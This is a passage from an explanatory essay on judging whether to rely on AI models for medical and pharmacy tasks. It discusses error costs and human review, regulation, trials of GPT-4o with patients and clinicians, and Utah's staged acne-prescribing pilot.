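Reusing the original prompts makes the comparison with the old result fair, but it also leaves the study open to contamination. Thousands of web pages discuss how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", and a model could have learned the answer from them without getting better at counting letters. For each failure that Queen and Zou found had disappeared, a tester could write new prompts of the same kind, which no model has been trained on, and check whether the failure returns.

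## Deciding whether to rely on a model for a task

Even if a benchmark is sound and up to date, the pharmacy chain still has to decide whether to let the chatbot answer its customers. Asking whether the model is trustworthy in general doesn't help much, because the same model might be fine for drafting replies that a pharmacist corrects and dangerous for a parent who asks about a feverish baby at midnight. The chain has to judge the model together with the task, the people who will use it and the checks on its answers, and a change in any of these can reverse the decision.

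One way to reach a decision has eight steps:

1. State the use. The chatbot will answer questions about medicines sold without a prescription and pass everything else to a pharmacist.
2. List the errors that would do harm, such as giving an adult dose for a child or missing a clash with blood thinners. A wrong opening time is annoying but doesn't belong on the list.
3. Set a tolerable rate for each harmful error, after finding out how often the pharmacists make it themselves.
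4. Test the chatbot on representative cases. The chain draws past questions at random, complete with spelling mistakes and missing details, and adds rare dangerous ones, which it scores separately.
5. Test people using the chatbot, by asking customers what they would do after reading its answers.
6. Release it in stages, starting with a few customers and a pharmacist who approves every answer.
7. Monitor it, by checking a random sample of answers and giving customers an easy way to report problems.
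8. Repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

A chain has to decide what failure rate it can tolerate before it tests the chatbot, because once it has seen the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the chatbot achieved. Some rates are too low to test for in practice. Since 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, a chain that can accept one dangerous answer in 10,000 would need about 30,000 such trials, and will probably have to rely on checks instead.

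### The cost of errors and of checking

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 2% of them, or 200, contain a serious error. If pharmacists review every answer before it goes out and catch 70% of the errors, they stop 140 and let 60 through.

Whether the review is worth it depends on what it costs and what an error costs. It pays for itself if

10,000 × cost of one review < 140 × cost of one error

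Reviewing therefore breaks even only if an error costs at least 71 times as much as a review. If a review takes £2 of a pharmacist's time, an error has to cost about £143.

The chain also needs to know what it would gain from the chatbot before deciding whether to use it at all. Suppose each answer saves £5 of staff time, for a total of £50,000 a month. The table shows how much of that is left after paying for reviews and errors.

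| Cost of a serious error | No review | Review at £2 | Review at £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £40,000 | £27,000 | £7,000 |
| £300 | −£10,000 | £12,000 | −£8,000 |
| £1,000 | −£150,000 | −£30,000 | −£50,000 |

If each error costs £50, the chain does best using the chatbot without review. At £300 an error, the chatbot is worth using only if review is cheap, and at £1,000 it isn't worth using at all.

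However, the table assumes that the staff never make serious errors. If they made serious errors in 1% of answers, they would make 100 a month, 40 more than the reviewed chatbot. At £1,000 an error and £2 a review, the chain would gain £70,000 a month from using the chatbot instead of losing £30,000. The chain therefore can't judge whether a 2% error rate is acceptable without also measuring how often its staff make serious errors.

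The chain could also review only the riskiest answers. Suppose software flags a fifth of the answers and these contain four-fifths of the errors. The pharmacists would catch 112 errors and 88 would get through, and the review would cost £4,000 instead of £20,000. If an error costs £300, this beats full review, with a gain of £19,600 compared with using error-free staff. It does not beat full review if an error costs £1,000.

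These calculations are only as reliable as the prices used in them. The chain saves on staff time, but the customer suffers from a bad answer, so a chain that counts only refunds and lawsuits will review too little. Few people would be willing to put a price on some errors, such as a fatal dose.

### Approval for a fixed use

Medical imaging software is easier to judge than a language model because it performs one task. Its maker names the condition, the kind of image and the kind of patient, then reports the software's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag.

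Regulators also use sensitivity and specificity to assess AI devices that examine suspicious moles, some of which are sensors that don't take pictures. Practical Dermatology's *The State of AI in Dermatology* reports that one such device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 32.5% in the DERM-ASSESS III trial. If doctors used it on 1,000 moles, 50 of them melanomas, it would flag about 48 melanomas and miss two, and it would also flag about 641 harmless moles. That is a lot of false alarms, but a missed melanoma can kill, while a biopsy is a minor procedure.

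The numbers apply only to the use that the trials covered. The sensitivity comes from 44 melanomas, of which the device missed two, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In another trial, primary care doctors had already wanted to biopsy every lesion, and nearly all the patients were white. A doctor can check whether a patient fits that description. A doctor can't make the same check for a general chatbot, because nobody can state its sensitivity without specifying what it is meant to detect, and its next user may ask about a mole, a dose or a tenancy agreement.

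US medical device law can treat language models differently from software that analyses images. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A chatbot sold for general use usually falls outside this definition, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional can review the basis for its advice. A language model that comments on a doctor's notes may therefore qualify, but an app that diagnoses patients from photographs would not.

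The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This suits a company that retrains its own image classifier. Planning changes is harder for a company that builds on another developer's language model, because that developer may change or withdraw the model on its own schedule.

Prescribing also involves the states, which license doctors. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA had authorised it, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that about 40 states have passed laws on how health providers may use AI. The firm also describes a federal proposal from July 2026 to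 give clinical software its own payment category in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. All the software it lists as examples has a fixed use, such as reading electrocardiograms or looking for eye disease in diabetics.

### The same model with patients and with clinicians

Two studies of GPT-4o show that its usefulness depends on who uses it and what checks are in place. In one, members of the public did no better with a language model than without one. In the other, clinicians made fewer errors with an assistant built on GPT-4o.

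*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would and mostly used web search.

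Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because they had too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models often answered without asking the questions a doctor would know to ask about a headache.

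Even when a model mentioned the right condition, many users failed to report it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Wording also affected the models' advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

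Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% on the questions while users scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told the University of Oxford (2026) that such systems need testing with real and varied users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

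The participants were acting out a scenario. Somebody with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously, but they might also panic. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the second study, which took place at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. While the officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o together with Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may ignore. A red warning marks a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but still makes every decision.

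Penda followed most of the eight steps. In 2024 it audited 100 responses from an earlier version of the tool and found none that were unsafe. Officers used that version in only about 60% of visits because they had to ask for its advice. In January 2025, Penda gave a new version, which ran automatically, to a randomly chosen half of its officers. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings it would have given without showing them.

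Monitoring showed that in the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the officer could see the warnings. Penda made the tool faster, coached its officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share then fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

To measure errors, 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of the errors remained.

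OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A more basic weakness is that the doctors judged the notes without seeing the patients. The tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

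A later trial, run from April to July 2025, used patients' health as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics and again randomised the officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anybody, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

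A study can also check whether better notes mean better care by having a second doctor examine the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after getting feedback from a language model. On-site doctors who treated the same patients assessed the plans without knowing which had come after the feedback. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

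The Oxford and Penda results differ for reasons that have little to do with the model, since both studies used GPT-4o. At Penda, a trained officer examined the patient, took the temperature and wrote down what mattered, so the model had much more information. It commented on an existing plan, and the officer could recognise bad advice. Penda also spent months adjusting the tool to its clinics, whereas the Oxford participants got an ordinary chat window. The Oxford trial measured correct answers about invented patients, while the Penda study measured errors in real notes, and neither shows that a chatbot makes patients healthier.

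### How old the evidence is

The Oxford trial appeared in February 2026, 21 months after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, which is a typical delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical papers on language models. Among randomised trials that named a model in the title or abstract, the median gap between the model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months. Across all types of study, the average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

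Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials they examined had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. The 22 trials of families still in development used models about as current as those in other studies, so the slowness of trials is not the main reason they test outdated models. Half of the randomised trials also did not specify which version they had used, so nobody can tell exactly what they tested.

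A hospital choosing a model in December 2026 has almost no trial evidence about the models available. Current models know more medicine than GPT-4o did and may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But users still decide what to tell a model and which of its suggestions to believe, so it would be unwise to assume that the problems in the Oxford trial have gone away. Bean and colleagues, who ran that trial, were unsure whether better models would help real users.

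Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. AI Consult would allow this, because it works with any general model. A trial could then test the model, screen, training and warnings together, and a shorter test could compare each new model with the previous one.

### What reviewers catch

Human review is strongly justified when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. A pharmacist can see that a customer is pregnant or ask what other medicines she takes. Reviewers also record the model's errors and give patients somebody to complain to. Their judgement is most useful if it is independent of the model's, so that they don't make the same mistakes.

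Reviewers miss errors, and fluent text makes errors harder to notice. Lawyers have filed invented cases that they could have looked up in minutes. Doctors also find it hard to agree on what counts as an error. At Penda, two doctors independently read the notes of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether the notes contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For treatment errors, this means they agreed on roughly 60% of visits, even with training and reference examples, when chance alone would give about 50%. If one doctor's check is the only safeguard, whether an error is flagged will depend a good deal on which doctor does the check.

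People also reject good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings from AI Consult. The experts rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the experts considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result from radiology, where doctors using AI were no better at reading chest X-rays than doctors working without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

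Reviewers may miss some errors because of how their work is arranged. If a model has a 2% error rate, a pharmacist checking its answers reads 49 acceptable ones for every bad one, and her attention probably slips at times. If the model improves and the rate falls to 0.2%, she reads 499 acceptable answers for every bad one. She may then catch a smaller share of the errors, which would cancel some of the model's improvement.

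The chain can test the assumed 70% catch rate by slipping answers with known errors into the queue and counting how many the pharmacists stop. If they stop 35 out of 50, the catch rate is 70%, give or take 13 points. The chain can also have pharmacists write down their own answers to some questions before they see the chatbot's, which makes it harder to agree out of habit.

### Utah's acne pilot

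A pilot that lets an app prescribe acne treatments to new patients began in Utah on 5 October 2026. Normally a doctor or another licensed clinician has to write the prescription. The state agreed not to enforce this rule against the app's maker, Nolla Health, for a year. Holland & Knight points out that the agreement covers only state rules, so FDA rules on medical devices still apply. The state says the agreement isn't an endorsement of the technology.

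The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, combines the score with answers about the patient's health, and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it can choose from eight creams and gels. The pilot excludes pregnant patients and people with severe acne, among others. Whatever technology the app uses, its job is closer to a recognition system's than to a general chatbot's, and it can't invent a drug because it chooses from a fixed list.

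Oversight loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician (two, according to Holland & Knight) approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly and physicians review them afterwards. After the 500th patient, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

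The app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug. The table shows the chance that reviewers see at least one serious error for different true error rates.

| True rate of serious errors | First 100, all noticed | First 500, all noticed | First 100, 70% noticed | First 500, 70% noticed |
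|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 7% | 30% |

The first 100 patients are enough to expose an app that often makes serious errors, and the first 500 will probably expose one that makes them in 1% of cases. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 will more likely than not go unseen among those 500, even if the physicians notice every error.

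The rule about hard stops is weaker than it looks, because it is tested only when a patient should be stopped. If five of the first 100 patients should be stopped and the app stops all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. After 500 patients, with 25 hard stops and no misses, it could still miss up to about 11%. Testing the app on invented patients could check this much better. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tried more than 10,000 cases beforehand. How reassuring that is depends on how many of those cases were hard stops.

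The 95% threshold works as a filter, since an app that really agreed with physicians 90% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But a high agreement rate doesn't show that the app is safe. Five disagreements could all be about which of two similar gels to use, or one could involve a drug that the patient must not have. A physician who sees the app's choice first may also agree too easily. Nolla reports over 96% agreement in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, which suggests that the app will probably pass.

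Once sampling begins, most errors will go unreviewed. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% contain a serious error. A 10% sample will contain one of the ten errors on average, and in about a third of months it will contain none. If an update to the app introduces a fault just after a monthly check, up to 1,000 patients could get a faulty prescription before the next check, compared with about 250 if checks are weekly. But there are other safeguards besides physicians. Patients have weekly check-ins and can message a doctor, and Nolla must tell the state about any adverse event within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

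Utah has faced objections over who reviews medical AI. An earlier pilot there, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Mondaq. The health law scholar Michelle Mello objected that there was little information about how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation (Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board sent a letter of concern, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs.

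The results from Doctronic's first five months broadly matched physicians' judgement, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians had reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has since begun an independent review. For Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews from the start.

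John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required of doctors. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies in effect that the stakes are low, since the likely side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling. For such drugs, reviewing 500 patients and then a sample of later ones seems a reasonable test, provided the exclusions work. That would not be enough for riskier drugs. Nolla is looking into prescribing birth control, and the combined pill causes blood clots in roughly one woman in 1,000 each year. Among 500 patients, the reviewers might not see any clots, even if the app were prescribing the pill to women whose risk was several times higher.
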